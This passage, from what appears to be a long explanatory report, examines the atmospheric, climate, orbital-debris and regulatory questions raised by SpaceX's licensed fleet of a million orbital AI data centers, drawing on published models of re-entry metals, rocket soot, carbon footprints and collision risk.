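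Metals could also change the polar clouds on which chlorine becomes reactive. Those clouds form on only a small fraction of the available particles, so even a few particles that are unusually good at starting ice crystals could have a large effect. Murphy's team considered this one of the main possibilities but had no measurement of how large the effect would be.

### Would the particles warm or cool the air?

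Alumina particles from burning satellites could cool the ground by reflecting some sunlight back to space, and researchers have considered using such particles to cool the planet on purpose. But the particles could also warm the air around them by absorbing heat rising from the Earth. The balance depends on their size and height, and scientists do not know either well enough to say which effect would be larger.

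In *Modeling the atmospheric transport and possible radiative impact of alumina aerosols*, Maloney, Portmann and colleagues (2025) simulated the release of 10,000 tons of alumina a year, an amount they considered plausible for 2040. They varied the latitude of the re-entries and the size of the particles. In the simulations, 20,000 to 40,000 tons accumulated in the stratosphere, equal to two to four years of emissions. Ferreira's team wrote that the particles might last for decades, but they studied how alumina forms rather than how it moves through the atmosphere.

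Maloney and colleagues found temperature changes of up to 1.5 °C in the middle and upper atmosphere over high southern latitudes. The winds of the southern polar vortex, which circle Antarctica in winter and trap very cold air, slowed by about 10%. Surprisingly, this weakened the ozone hole, because a slower vortex lets in more warm, ozone-rich air and fewer icy clouds form.

The model included the change in the winds, which would protect ozone over Antarctica, but left out all chemistry, including the reactions on alumina that would destroy ozone. Its result is therefore no reason to expect that burning satellites would help the ozone layer. In some runs the northern vortex also became stronger, which would tend to increase ozone loss over the Arctic. Maloney called the study a "baby step" and hopes to repeat it with chemistry.

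If each satellite weighed three and a half tons, SpaceX would reach the modeled 10,000 tons a year with a fleet of 29,000 to 120,000. The full million would produce 8 to 35 times as much. Multiplying the temperature changes by the same factor would be meaningless, because more crowded particles collide more often, grow larger and fall out sooner. But an effect detectable in a model at 10,000 tons a year could well be large at 84,000 or 350,000. In *Modelling the transport of ablated space debris particles in the atmosphere* (2026), Hawkins, Egan and colleagues are now testing how the particles' initial size affects how far they travel and how long they stay up.

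SpaceX's ambitions go beyond the fleet in its application. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives Musk's goal as 1 to 10 million tons of satellites a year and calls the 10,000 tons of alumina in Maloney's model "tiny" by comparison. The comparison is inexact because only part of each satellite would become alumina, but a million tons of satellites a year would still eventually yield 120,000 to 500,000 tons of alumina a year.

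Dykema suspects that changes in the circulation of the stratosphere could matter more than ozone loss, because they might move storm tracks or cause droughts and floods. This concern is reasoned but not yet quantified. Maloney's simulations showed clear changes in the middle and upper atmosphere, but not in the weather below.

### SpaceX's answer

In its March filing, SpaceX wrote that commenters "reasonably ask" about launches and re-entries, and it acknowledged gaps in the science. It promised to work with NASA, the National Science Foundation and other agencies to improve models of how satellites burn up. It also said it would deploy the fleet in phases, starting with a "significantly smaller number of satellites and re-entries" than the license allows, so that it could monitor the effects and make "any necessary adjustments before scaling."

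The most useful offer is to time some re-entries so that scientists can observe them. Researchers have already shown that such observation can work by tracing a lithium plume to a particular Falcon 9 stage, the first time anyone had done so at heights of 80 to 110 km, according to Inside Climate News' *What Goes Up Must Come Down*. With advance notice, scientists could have planes and lasers ready, and Starlink satellites re-enter often enough to start now. Scientists could then determine how much of each metal vaporizes, what it turns into and how large the particles are.

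The filing also presents reusable rockets as an advantage, since SpaceX would not have to discard upper stages. Rocket stages made up more than 80% of the mass that re-entered in 2024, but the total that year, before burning, was only about 1,600 tons. Reuse would remove today's largest source of metal, but the satellites would add hundreds of times as much.

Phased deployment is sensible, but SpaceX did not say how large or long the first phase would be, at what level of pollution the company would stop, or who would judge the results. Boley, who co-wrote the ring study, told Pultarova that "we have to understand that before we actually launch a million satellites."

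The effects that matter most would also be hard to detect during a small first phase. Suppose SpaceX began with 10,000 data centers of three and a half tons each. About 2,000 would come down each year and produce 800 to 3,500 tons of alumina. Today's re-entries produce about 750 tons a year if all their aluminum oxidizes, so instruments should easily pick up the extra metal. But Maloney's team found only small changes in temperature at 10,000 tons, in a simulation with much less noise than the real atmosphere. At about a third of that amount or less, natural swings from year to year would probably hide any change in ozone or wind. Monitoring could therefore find nothing wrong during the first phase even if the full fleet would do real damage. To predict the full fleet's effects, SpaceX would need laboratory work and better models, neither of which requires launching anything.

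Timing is another difficulty. If SpaceX starts in late 2027, its first satellites will reach the end of their five-year lives in late 2032, and the dust will take several more years to build up. The FCC's approval requires the company to have its first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and the full fleet by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). If SpaceX waited until about 2035 for good data, it would have only five years to launch nearly all of the fleet. If it kept launching in the meantime, it would still have to dispose of all the satellites already in orbit when the results came in.

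### Could dead satellites go up instead?

SpaceX has raised the option of moving dead satellites above 2,000 km, where there is almost no air to slow them down, so their metal would stay out of the atmosphere for centuries or longer. This could work for a few satellites, and it would also avoid the nitrogen oxides from reentry.

Leaving dead satellites in orbit would be a poor solution for a constellation of a million. At 200,000 a year, another million would accumulate every five years, each with hundreds of square meters of panels and unable to avoid collisions. *Report on LEO satellite impacts on ground-based optical astronomy* (2025) warns that satellites above 700 km already contribute the most to the danger of runaway collisions, and that small debris from those collisions brightens the night sky. Schulz and colleagues, who have documented the pollution from re-entry, still call re-entry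 the only viable way to clear objects from low Earth orbit.

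## Do the launches cancel the gain from leaving the ground?

Orbital data centers would pollute the air on the way up as well as on the way down. Every launch produces carbon dioxide, and much of a rocket's soot goes straight into the stratosphere. The companies argue that orbit would still be better for the environment because it spares land, water and grid power on the ground. On carbon dioxide alone, their argument is strong if the alternative is a data center that runs on gas, but weak if it runs on clean power. Soot could change the conclusion about gas, and scientists know very little about how much soot Starship produces.

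### What comes out of the engines

Starship burns liquid methane with liquid oxygen. Complete combustion would leave only carbon dioxide and water:

CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

*Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (Ohs, Stock and colleagues, 2025) calculates that burning the 1,030 tons of methane in one Starship would produce about 2,830 tons of carbon dioxide. It would also produce about 2,300 tons of water vapor. Real rockets carry slightly more fuel than their oxygen can burn completely, so the exhaust also contains carbon monoxide and some soot. The heat of the exhaust turns nitrogen in the air into nitrogen oxides.

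A typical rocket burns about two thirds of its propellant above the tropopause, the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere. According to *Space Sustainability*, reusable stages also burn propellant on the way back, once high in the atmosphere to slow down and again near the ground to land.

Soot is a tiny part of the exhaust by weight, but it does most of the harm. Near the ground, rain washes soot out of the air within days or weeks. The stratosphere has no rain, so soot there leaves only by sinking slowly or drifting down with the air. Tsigaridis, Field and colleagues simulated this with a NASA climate model in *Composition and Climate Impacts of increasing launches to Low Earth Orbit*. In the simulation without rockets, soot stayed in the air for 5.3 days on average. The soot that rockets added built up until it equaled two to two and a half years of launch emissions,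 which means it stayed up about 150 times as long.

Soot at that height also absorbs more sunlight, because it is above nearly all the clouds. Peter Howson of Northumbria University writes in Open Forum's *AI in orbit?* that soot in the upper atmosphere has 500 times the warming effect of the same amount at ground level. The longer stay would explain a factor of about 150, and the extra sunlight could plausibly explain the rest.

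### Where the figure of 77,000 launches comes from

The highest published estimate is that SpaceX would need up to 77,000 Starship launches to put a million data centers in orbit, or about 15,300 a year for five years, which is one every 34 minutes. Ars Technica made the estimate, and Pultarova repeated it in *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit*. There were 324 orbital launch attempts worldwide in 2025, according to AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026).

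The estimate is based on a satellite weight of 7.5 tons and a Starship payload of about 100 tons. Thirteen satellites would then fit on one flight, and a million would take 76,923 flights. Both weights could be wrong. Forethought expects a fully reusable Starship to carry 150 tons and notes that SpaceX has claimed 200 tons for a later version. The table shows how many launches SpaceX would need each year to deploy 200,000 satellites a year.

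| Mass of one satellite | 100 tons per launch | 150 tons per launch | 200 tons per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tons | 4,000 | 2,700 | 2,000 |
| 3.5 tons | 7,100 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| 7.5 tons | 15,400 | 10,000 | 7,700 |

The satellite's mass is the less certain of the two. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* quotes Musk's figure of 10,000 tons of satellites per gigawatt, which is 10 kg per kilowatt, or 1.2 tons for a 120-kilowatt satellite. *Orbital Data Centers* (Slava G., 2026) uses a benchmark of about 40 kg per kilowatt, which gives 4.8 tons. The 7.5-ton estimate implies more than 60 kg per kilowatt, over six times Musk's figure. So 15,300 launches a year is pessimistic, and the minimum of 5,000 that Marais and Barker gave in November fits SpaceX's own numbers better.

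SpaceX would have to keep launching at the same rate after completing the fleet, to replace satellites that reach the end of their five-year lifespans.

### What the models tested

Earlier models covered far fewer launches and older fuels. Ryan, Marais and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Rocket Launch and Space Debris Air Pollutant Emissions*, started from the launches and re-entries of 2019 and found that these reduced global ozone by only about 0.01%.

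In *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*, Revell, Bannister and colleagues (2025) assumed much faster growth by 2030, with each of 17 sites launching a rocket either every week or every three days. They assumed rockets would still burn the fuels used in 2019, which did not include methane. Chlorine and soot caused most of the ozone loss in their simulations.

The chlorine comes from solid-fuel boosters. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied it separately in *The impact of rocket-emitted chlorine on stratospheric ozone*, at 10, 52 and 120 times the emissions of 2019. Starship has no solid-fuel boosters, so its launches would avoid the harm from chlorine but not the harm from soot.

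Tsigaridis and colleagues modeled the scenario closest to what SpaceX is planning. They simulated 1,000 and 10,000 launches a year of a methane-fueled rocket that carries 80 tons, under the climate expected for 2050. They ran each case for 60 simulated years, with launches from Florida or New Zealand, and tested the pollutants separately and together.

| Study | Launches a year | Exhaust | Soot, tons a year | Ozone loss |
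|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revell and colleagues | 884 | 2019 fuels | 1,700 | 0.17% |
| Revell and colleagues | 2,040 | 2019 fuels | 4,250 | 0.29% |
| Li and colleagues | about 5,000 | chlorine only | none | 0.23% |
| Tsigaridis and colleagues | 1,000 | methane | 8,400 | 0.6% |
| Tsigaridis and colleagues | 10,000 | methane | 84,000 | 4.2% |

The last two ozone figures are for soot alone. The first two ozone figures and the chlorine figure leave out the polar regions. The 0.17% loss is too small to distinguish from natural variation.

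In the NASA model, the water vapor in rocket exhaust raised the amount in the stratosphere by only about 2% even at 10,000 launches a year, and the nitrogen oxides had almost no effect. But soot warmed the stratosphere by up to about 1 °C at 1,000 launches a year and 5 °C at 10,000. It also warmed the tropopause, which is normally so cold that it keeps most moisture out of the stratosphere. More water vapor then entered from below, and the stratosphere's total rose by 7% at 1,000 launches and 50% at 10,000. Water vapor is a greenhouse gas, and it also changes the chemistry of the stratosphere.

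The 4.2% ozone loss that 10,000 launches a year could cause would be very serious. It would be about twice the loss that remains today from refrigerants and similar chemicals, which Revell and colleagues put at about 2% outside the polar regions. It would also be several times the 0.2 to 0.9% loss that a crude extrapolation gives for Starmind's re-entries. Launches may therefore be a greater danger to ozone than satellites burning up.

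However, the 4.2% comes from a single model, and Tsigaridis and colleagues were still trying to explain the ozone response. Ozone fell at the poles but rose in parts of the tropics. The team also set ocean temperatures in advance, so the simulations cannot show how much the Earth's surface would warm.

The warming of the stratosphere is better established, because other models give similar results. In an earlier NOAA model, 10,000 tons of soot a year warmed it by up to 1.4 °C. Revell and colleagues found warming of up to 1 °C in the northern summer with less than half as much soot.

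### How far beyond the models would SpaceX go?

The estimate of 15,300 launches a year is seven and a half times the highest number that Revell and colleagues tested, and one and a half times the number in the larger NASA case. They called for more research on soot in case heavy methane rockets began to launch weekly, whereas SpaceX would be launching 42 a day under this estimate.

A Starship could also emit more soot than the rocket in the NASA model. Tsigaridis and colleagues assumed 7.5 grams of soot per kilogram of propellant at high altitude, and their rocket released 8.4 tons per launch. Forethought puts Starship's propellant at 4,500 tons. If two thirds of that burned above the tropopause and produced soot at the same rate, each launch would release about 22 tons. At 15,300 launches a year, the total would be about 340,000 tons, four times as much as in the larger NASA case. Even 5,000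 launches a year would produce more soot than that case.

The least certain number in this calculation is the 7.5 grams. When Tsigaridis and colleagues wrote their paper in 2024, nobody had published a measurement of soot from a methane rocket engine, so they assumed a quarter of the usual figure for kerosene. If the true figure were a tenth of theirs, 10,000 launches would release only as much soot as their smaller case. Marais told Pultarova that a Starship could produce "quite similar amounts of black carbon" to a Falcon 9, because it burns cleaner fuel but much more of it. Since Starship carries six to nine times the cargo, that would still mean much less soot per satellite.

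Wongprapinkul et al. (2026), in *Dependence of Atmospheric and Climate Impacts on Launch Latitude and Seasonal Variation*, found that the effect of soot on the climate depends on the latitude and season of the launches as well as on the amount of soot. Revell and colleagues assumed fairly large soot particles and warned that much smaller ones could heat the stratosphere more and destroy more ozone.

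SpaceX could settle the largest uncertainty by measuring the soot from its engines and publishing the results.

### What would orbit spare?

Pultarova cites a forecast that AI data centers on the ground could use up to 17% of US electricity by 2030. Some local officials have begun to resist new centers because of the land, power and cooling water they need. SpaceX's million satellites would generate 120 gigawatts, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). Over a year, that would equal about a quarter of US electricity use.

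Starcloud claims that an orbital data center could emit a tenth as much carbon as one on the ground powered by natural gas, according to Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound*. But several independent estimates disagree widely, mostly because they compare orbital data centers with ground ones that use different kinds of power.

Sarwar, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Orbital AI Computing*, studied a standard Nvidia server with eight AI chips. Ohs and colleagues had earlier compared ordinary computer processors. Both teams assumed the data center on the ground had its own solar panels and batteries. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) compares against gas power instead. Carbon Trust, a British climate consultancy, compared a 5-gigawatt orbital data center with both the American grid and the much cleaner Nordic grids.

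The table gives their results in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Carbon dioxide equivalent is the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming as the pollutants emitted. The last two rows spread the launch emissions over five years of operation.

| Estimate | Orbit | Ground | Power source on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohs and colleagues | 52–66 | 34 | solar panels and batteries |
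| Sarwar and colleagues | 162–198 | 34 | solar panels and batteries |
| *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* | 4–7 | 500 | natural gas |
| Carbon Trust | 32 | about 310, or near zero | US grid, or Nordic grid |

In the first three rows, the lower figure for orbit is for Starship and the higher one for Falcon 9.

### Why the estimates differ

Ohs and colleagues' result depends heavily on batteries. They added the battery's footprint to every kilowatt-hour, as if all the power passed through it. That may suit a satellite that enters the Earth's shadow on every orbit, but one in a dawn-dusk orbit rarely needs its battery. Without batteries, by their figures, the footprint is 6 grams per kilowatt-hour in orbit with Starship and 14 on the ground, because a panel in space collects much more sunlight. A battery large enough for a 20-minute shadow would add only a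 few grams per kilowatt-hour.

The current version of the study found that processors at full load caused 1.6 to 2 times as many emissions in orbit as on the ground. Scientific American described the difference as "an order of magnitude", which is much more than this result supports.

Sarwar and colleagues used the same software, so their results have the same problem with batteries. Launching and burning up the server itself accounted for only about 18 of the 108 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in their Starship case. They acknowledge that their comparison leaves out data centers on the ordinary grid.

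The very low figures in *Tether-Based Architecture* are based on a node that weighs 10 kg and uses 2 kilowatts, half the mass per kilowatt that Musk has promised. They also include only the carbon dioxide from burning the propellant, not soot or emissions from manufacturing or re-entry.

Carbon Trust assumed 2,000 launches at 3,500 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent each, or 7 million tons in all. It concluded that an orbital data center would not come close to offsetting these emissions within the useful life of an AI chip, which it puts at one to three years. But it also estimates that the same data center on the US grid would emit 13.5 million tons a year, and avoiding those emissions would offset the launches in about six months. Its conclusion therefore holds only if the data center would otherwise run on a very clean grid.

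### One satellite, step by step

Unlike these estimates, the following calculation is based on the satellite SpaceX has described. It assumes the heavy mass of 7.5 tons, 13 satellites per launch and five years of operation at a full 120 kilowatts.

1. The satellite produces 120 kilowatts × 43,800 hours, or about 5.3 million kilowatt-hours.
2. Its share of the carbon dioxide from one launch is 2,830 ÷ 13, or 218 tons. That is 41 grams per kilowatt-hour.
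3. Ohs and colleagues count 13.2 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for every ton of satellite that burns up, because of the nitrogen oxides this creates. For 7.5 tons, that makes 99 tons, or 19 grams per kilowatt-hour.
4. The total is about 60 grams per kilowatt-hour.

For two-ton satellites launched 75 at a time, the total falls to about 12 grams. By this count, both versions would be far cleaner than a data center running on gas, at 500 grams, or on the US grid, at about 310. Only the lighter version would be cleaner than solar panels and batteries on the ground, and neither would be cleaner than a grid with almost no emissions.

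Counting the effects of a launch besides carbon dioxide could change the result. Andrew Wilson, who studies the sustainability of spaceflight at Glasgow Caledonian University, told Pultarova that one Starship launch produces around 76,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, 27 times the figure for carbon dioxide alone. With Wilson's figure, the heavy satellite's emissions rise to about 1,130 grams per kilowatt-hour, more than twice those of gas. The light satellite's emissions rise to about 200 grams, still lower than those of gas or the US grid but much higher than those of solar power.

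Howson gives a similar figure, about 80,000 tons, but calls it carbon dioxide, which is impossible because a thousand tons of methane contains only enough carbon for 2,750 tons of carbon dioxide. The rest of Wilson's total must come from other pollutants or other stages of the rocket's life. Pultarova gives no breakdown, but soot is the most likely reason for such a large gap.

The carbon dioxide equivalent of soot also depends on the period used for the comparison. Soot falls out of the stratosphere within a few years, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a ton of soot is equivalent to much more carbon dioxide over 20 years than over 100. If SpaceX stopped launching, the warming from its soot would soon fade, but launches to maintain a permanent fleet would keep replacing the soot.

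The calculation leaves out several factors that count against orbit. The chip failures that Forethought expects would raise a satellite's emissions per unit of computing by roughly a quarter. If the chips were useful for only three years, the emissions would rise by two thirds. The calculation also omits the nitrogen oxides from Starship's returning upper stage and the emissions from making the propellant, rocket and satellite. In orbit's favor, a data center on the ground needs extra electricity for cooling.

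Orbital data centers are therefore most likely to be cleaner than those on the ground if the satellites are light, Starship produces little soot and the alternative is a data center running on fossil power. That alternative is realistic today but may be less so in the 2030s, when most of the satellites would fly. Carbon Trust argues that the money would do more good if spent on renewable power on the ground.

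Orbit has a clearer advantage for data collected in space. A satellite that photographs the Earth can discard cloudy pictures before sending the rest down. Ohs and colleagues calculate that, if the data must pass through one other satellite on its way to the ground, processing it in orbit saves carbon when it shrinks the data to at most 70% of its original size with Starship, or 50% with Falcon 9. Most AI work doesn't save carbon this way, because the questions come from people on the ground.

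### What a carbon count leaves out

A data center on the ground running on clean power and one in orbit could have the same carbon footprint but do very different kinds of damage. A carbon footprint doesn't include ozone loss from soot, metals from re-entry or light in the night sky. It also leaves out some of the harms that moving to orbit would avoid, such as land use, noise and local air pollution from gas turbines.

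Saving water is one of the companies' better arguments. Howson objects that a typical spaceport releases around 2 million liters with every launch to protect the pad from heat and catch dust. At 15,300 launches a year, that would be about 31 billion liters, or 0.03 liters per kilowatt-hour of the fleet's output. Data centers that cool by evaporation often use a liter or more per kilowatt-hour. The damage from launches would be concentrated around the launch sites. Howson writes that SpaceX has repeatedly broken environmental laws by letting contaminated runoff from Starship launches reach protected waters off Texas.

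The satellites would also permanently remove valuable materials from use. Recyclers can recover gold, copper and other metals from old servers on the ground, although much of this material already goes unrecycled. Ars Technica's *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* (2026) points out that a satellite that burns up leaves nothing to recover. SpaceX would have to replace the metals in 200,000 satellites every year.

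## Could collisions make these orbits unusable?

The danger of collisions depends mostly on malfunctions, whereas launches and re-entries would pollute the air even if every satellite worked as planned. A satellite that loses power or propulsion keeps circling the Earth at about 7.5 km a second but can no longer avoid other objects.

### How one collision leads to others

Two objects whose orbits cross in low Earth orbit typically meet at about 10 km a second. At that speed, a 1 kg fragment carries about 50 million joules by Marcy's calculation, as much energy as 12 kg of TNT. A collision between two whole satellites can produce thousands of fragments, which spread out around the Earth and can hit other satellites. If collisions create fragments faster than the air removes them, the amount of debris keeps growing even without new launches. Scientists call this chain reaction the Kessler syndrome.

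Drag from the air removes debris much faster at lower altitudes. At 500 km there is enough air to bring most fragments down within years. Near 1,000 km the air is a few hundred times thinner, and fragments can stay up for centuries.

In 2009 a working Iridium phone satellite hit a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251. Fragments from that collision and from a 2007 Chinese anti-satellite test still make up much of a peak in tracked debris at about 800 km, according to *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites simulations in which the orbits above 600 to 800 km are already crowded enough for debris to keep growing by itself. A newer study puts the main Starlink layer, at about 550 km, over that threshold too. But debris grows slowly at first, and runaway growth takes decades to centuries to develop.

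### Days to a collision

Because the Kessler syndrome is so slow, Thiele and colleagues proposed a measure of more immediate danger, the CRASH Clock. It gives the expected time until a possible collision if every satellite stopped maneuvering. They divided low Earth orbit into layers 1 km thick, counted the tracked objects in each and treated them like molecules in a gas. For objects of one kind, the number of collisions per second in a layer is

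*N*² × *A* × *v* / 2*V*

Here *N* is the number of objects, *A* the target area for a collision between two of them, *v* their typical relative speed and *V* the volume of the layer. Because *N* is squared, doubling the number of satellites quadruples the number of collisions. The team added up the rates for all layers and all pairings of satellites, rocket stages and debris. It counted any two satellites that passed within 10 meters of each other as a possible collision.

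The table combines values from the paper with others from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page. The last column follows from the clock.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 1, 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| June 25, 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| January 26, 2026 | 3.8 days | 23% |
| March 20, 2026 | 3.0 days | 28% |
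| May 4, 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

None of this is a forecast, because satellites maneuver to avoid collisions. Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance maneuvers between June and November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes. The clock also doesn't show when a runaway series of collisions would begin. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which did lasting damage but did not end shipping. The number of days depends on what counts as a near miss. When the near-miss distances for satellites are cut by about half, the June 2025 value rises from 5.5 days to 23, though the downward trend is the same. The clock leaves out debris too small to track.

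It measures how quickly operators would have to recover if they lost control or lost track of their satellites. Live Science's *Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another* reports that Thiele told Space.com a solar storm is the most likely cause of such a loss. A storm heats the upper atmosphere, which swells and drags on satellites unpredictably. Estimates of a satellite's position can then be off by several kilometers. During the storm of May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low Earth orbit maneuvered within three days to hold their orbits. The great storm of 1859 was at least twice as intense as the 2024 storm.

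### A million satellites in narrow layers

SpaceX's plan depends on very precise traffic control. The layout in its March filing has 25 layers of 30-degree orbits within 32 km of altitude. Each layer has 30 orbital planes of 333 satellites. Any two planes in a layer cross at two points, so a satellite at 700 km would cross the paths of others 58 times per orbit, or about every 100 seconds, with only timing to prevent collisions.

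Each Sun-synchronous layer has a single plane, so its satellites follow one another and never cross. But if SpaceX uses both kinds of dawn-dusk plane, as Boley and colleagues infer, satellites in different layers would pass almost head-on above the equator, at nearly 15 km a second. If the layers were evenly spaced, they would be less than 2 km apart. The 30-degree and Sun-synchronous groups also overlap in altitude, from 707 to 718 km and from 967 to 978 km.

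Starcloud and Cowboy Space want the same region, and no single operator would control the spacing between fleets. In *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, Smith (2026) calls the concern about collisions in these shared orbits "real." Poor communication was the main cause of the 2009 collision, according to Thiele and colleagues. Communication also failed in 2019, when a European satellite had to move out of the way of a Starlink satellite because a bug in SpaceX's alert system had hidden the rising risk.

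The satellites' size raises the risk of collision. Thiele and colleagues note that two thin objects tumbling at random collide, on average, when their centers are within about 0.3 times their length. For data centers with a 70-meter wingspan, that distance is 21 meters. The CRASH Clock uses 10 meters, so the target area for data centers is more than four times as large.

Dead satellites are the hardest part of the problem. If 1% of the data centers fail in orbit, as about 1% of Starlinks have, a fleet of a million would include some 10,000 that cannot maneuver. Working satellites can steer around them, but two dead ones cannot avoid each other. The formula gives a rough idea of how often they would meet in SpaceX's 30-degree group between 946 and 978 km:

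1. The group has 249,750 satellites, so 1% is about 2,500.
2. The layer of space they occupy has a volume of about 22 billion cubic kilometers.
3. The target area is 0.0014 square kilometers and the relative speed about 10 km a second.
4. The result is one collision about every six days.

The formula assumes orbits at every possible tilt. For satellites that all have nearly the same tilt, the collision rate is about half as high, so one every week or two is a better estimate. Each collision would leave thousands of fragments at an altitude where they could stay for centuries.

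This result depends heavily on the failure rate. If only 0.1% of the satellites failed at that altitude, collisions between dead satellites would be a hundred times rarer, or one every two or three years. SpaceX can reasonably argue that the rate would be below 1%, because it plans to release satellites at low altitude, where those with early faults would soon fall back. But dead satellites would accumulate with each five-year generation. Drag would pull large, light panels out of the group at 700 km within a few years, but near 1,000 km this could take a decade or more. On their way down, the dead satellites would pass through every layer below.

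### NASA's questions and SpaceX's answers

In March NASA asked SpaceX to consider the effects on NASA's missions, but it did not ask the FCC to reject the plan. NASA said it needed more information on the orbits and the deployment schedule to work out when its rockets could still launch. It also worried that the lasers linking the satellites could interfere with sensitive instruments in space and with star trackers, the cameras that spacecraft use to determine which way they are pointing. It was also concerned about how the satellites would be disposed of. In April NASA complained that Starcloud had not provided enough information to calculate the risk of collisions.

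SpaceX called NASA's comments constructive and promised to share its deployment schedules and orbital data before operations begin. It said it moves its satellites in response to a lower collision risk than any other operator does, and publishes updated predictions of their positions about once an hour. It also promised that each satellite would carry enough propellant to climb, avoid collisions and reach its disposal orbit.

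Amazon had warned of a "wall of satellites" that would block other companies' launches. SpaceX called this "absurd" and calculated that its fleet would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km. That figure counts a tube 1 km wide around each sample orbit, and the arithmetic is correct. But it is a poor measure of safety, because each satellite travels the length of its tube about every 100 minutes and many of the tubes cross. Today's satellites also take up a tiny share of the available space, yet objects in low Earth orbit would pass within 1 km of each other every 36 seconds if nobody maneuvered.

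SpaceX's strongest evidence is its record, since it said it had only one inactive satellite in orbit while operating more than 10,000. This can be true even if about 1% have failed, because Starlinks fly low enough that failed ones fall back within a few years. A satellite that failed at 1,000 km would still be in orbit after that time. SpaceX acknowledged the problem of "passively decaying objects" and said it was developing designs to reduce the risk, but it put off a detailed analysis until it had chosen its altitudes and finished the design.

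Releasing satellites at low altitudes also has a drawback, because each one must then climb safely through the altitudes where astronauts live. SpaceX says a Starlink-class satellite spends one to three days in tests and then 15 to 17 days climbing to an altitude above the International Space Station. If data centers took as long, launching 200,000 a year would mean about 9,000 were testing or climbing at any one time, nearly as many as the Starlinks now in orbit.

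### What the FCC decided about debris

The FCC did not accept SpaceX's debris plan for most of the fleet. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) quotes the order's description of the decision as "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part." The order allows six altitude bands. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that the agency accepted the debris plan for the two below 600 km. The other four start at 686 km or higher, and SpaceX must submit a final debris plan and have its license modified before deploying satellites there.

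About five in six of the satellites would fly in those four higher bands. SpaceX's March layout put all 998,240 satellites there. The May design that Boley and colleagues modeled has about 200,000 more, which matches the addition of two lower bands.

The dividing line at 600 km makes sense because drag limits the harm below it, even if a satellite fails completely. The FCC had already used this line in January 2026, when it approved another 7,500 Starlink satellites but put off a decision on 14,988 others meant for orbits above 600 km (SatNews, 2026).

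The FCC also deferred SpaceX's request to dispose of some satellites without bringing them down. It normally requires satellites in these orbits to re-enter within five years of the end of their missions. SpaceX wants the option of moving some satellites in the higher bands to disposal orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the Sun. It must justify any such alternative before it launches the satellites concerned.

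A satellite in one of the highest bands, at 1,000 km, would have to change its speed by about 0.45 km a second to spiral up past 2,000 km on low-thrust engines, only slightly more than it needs to spiral down into thick air. Reaching an orbit around the Sun would take about 7 km a second, nearly 20 times as much as coming down, so each satellite would have to carry much more propellant for its whole working life. Neither method would help with satellites that have already failed, which pose the greatest risk.

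The deferral gives the FCC leverage, though not immediately. SpaceX must have 100,000 satellites working by November 2035 to keep its license. The two lower bands have room for about twice that many, so the company could meet that deadline without an approved plan for the higher bands. SpaceX would need one to reach the next milestone, 500,000 satellites by November 2038.

SpaceX must report to the FCC twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often it responded to a close approach. Those reports would give outsiders some evidence of how well collision avoidance works, but a fleet at 550 km would be a poor test of what happens to dead satellites at 1,000 km.

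### Pieces that reach the ground

Satellites that come down as planned can still hurt people if parts survive the heat of re-entry. At 200,000 re-entries a year, satellites that only just met NASA's safety limit would cause about 20 casualties a year. To keep the expected number below one, each satellite would have to be more than 20 times safer than the limit requires.

An operator can try to bring a working satellite down over open ocean, but a dead one can fall anywhere along its path. Satellites in the 30-degree orbits pass over the tropics and subtropics, where a large share of the world's people live, and those in Sun-synchronous orbits pass over almost every country.

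## Can regulators require an environmental review?

Before it licensed Starmind, the FCC examined how SpaceX would limit debris, but it did not study how the fleet would affect the air or the night sky. The US law most likely to require such a study is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970. On September 30, 2026, the FCC adopted a rule that exempts satellites from that law. A court could overturn the rule, and the wording of NEPA gives opponents a stronger case than they had against Starlink.

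### How the law works

NEPA requires a federal agency to consider the environmental effects of a major decision, including a decision to license a private project, before making it. If the agency expects significant effects, it prepares an environmental impact statement, a detailed study that compares the project with alternatives. If it is unsure, it can start with a shorter environmental assessment. It can also adopt a categorical exclusion, which exempts a class of decisions from detailed review because they normally have no significant effect.

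In a full NEPA review, the FCC would have had to publish the evidence, consider smaller fleets and respond to critics before making a decision. It could still have licensed a million satellites, because NEPA does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option.

The delay might have been short. Since 2023, NEPA has set a two-year limit for impact statements, though agencies can extend it. If the FCC had started one in July 2026, when the environmental groups petitioned, it would have been due in mid-2028, less than a year after SpaceX hopes to start deploying satellites by the thousand.

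### An exclusion from 1986

The FCC adopted its categorical exclusion in 1986, more than a decade before the first Iridium phone satellites launched. It covers nearly all of the agency's licensing decisions, on the grounds that they "individually and cumulatively" have no significant effect on the environment. The few exceptions mostly concern structures on the ground, such as antenna towers in wilderness areas.

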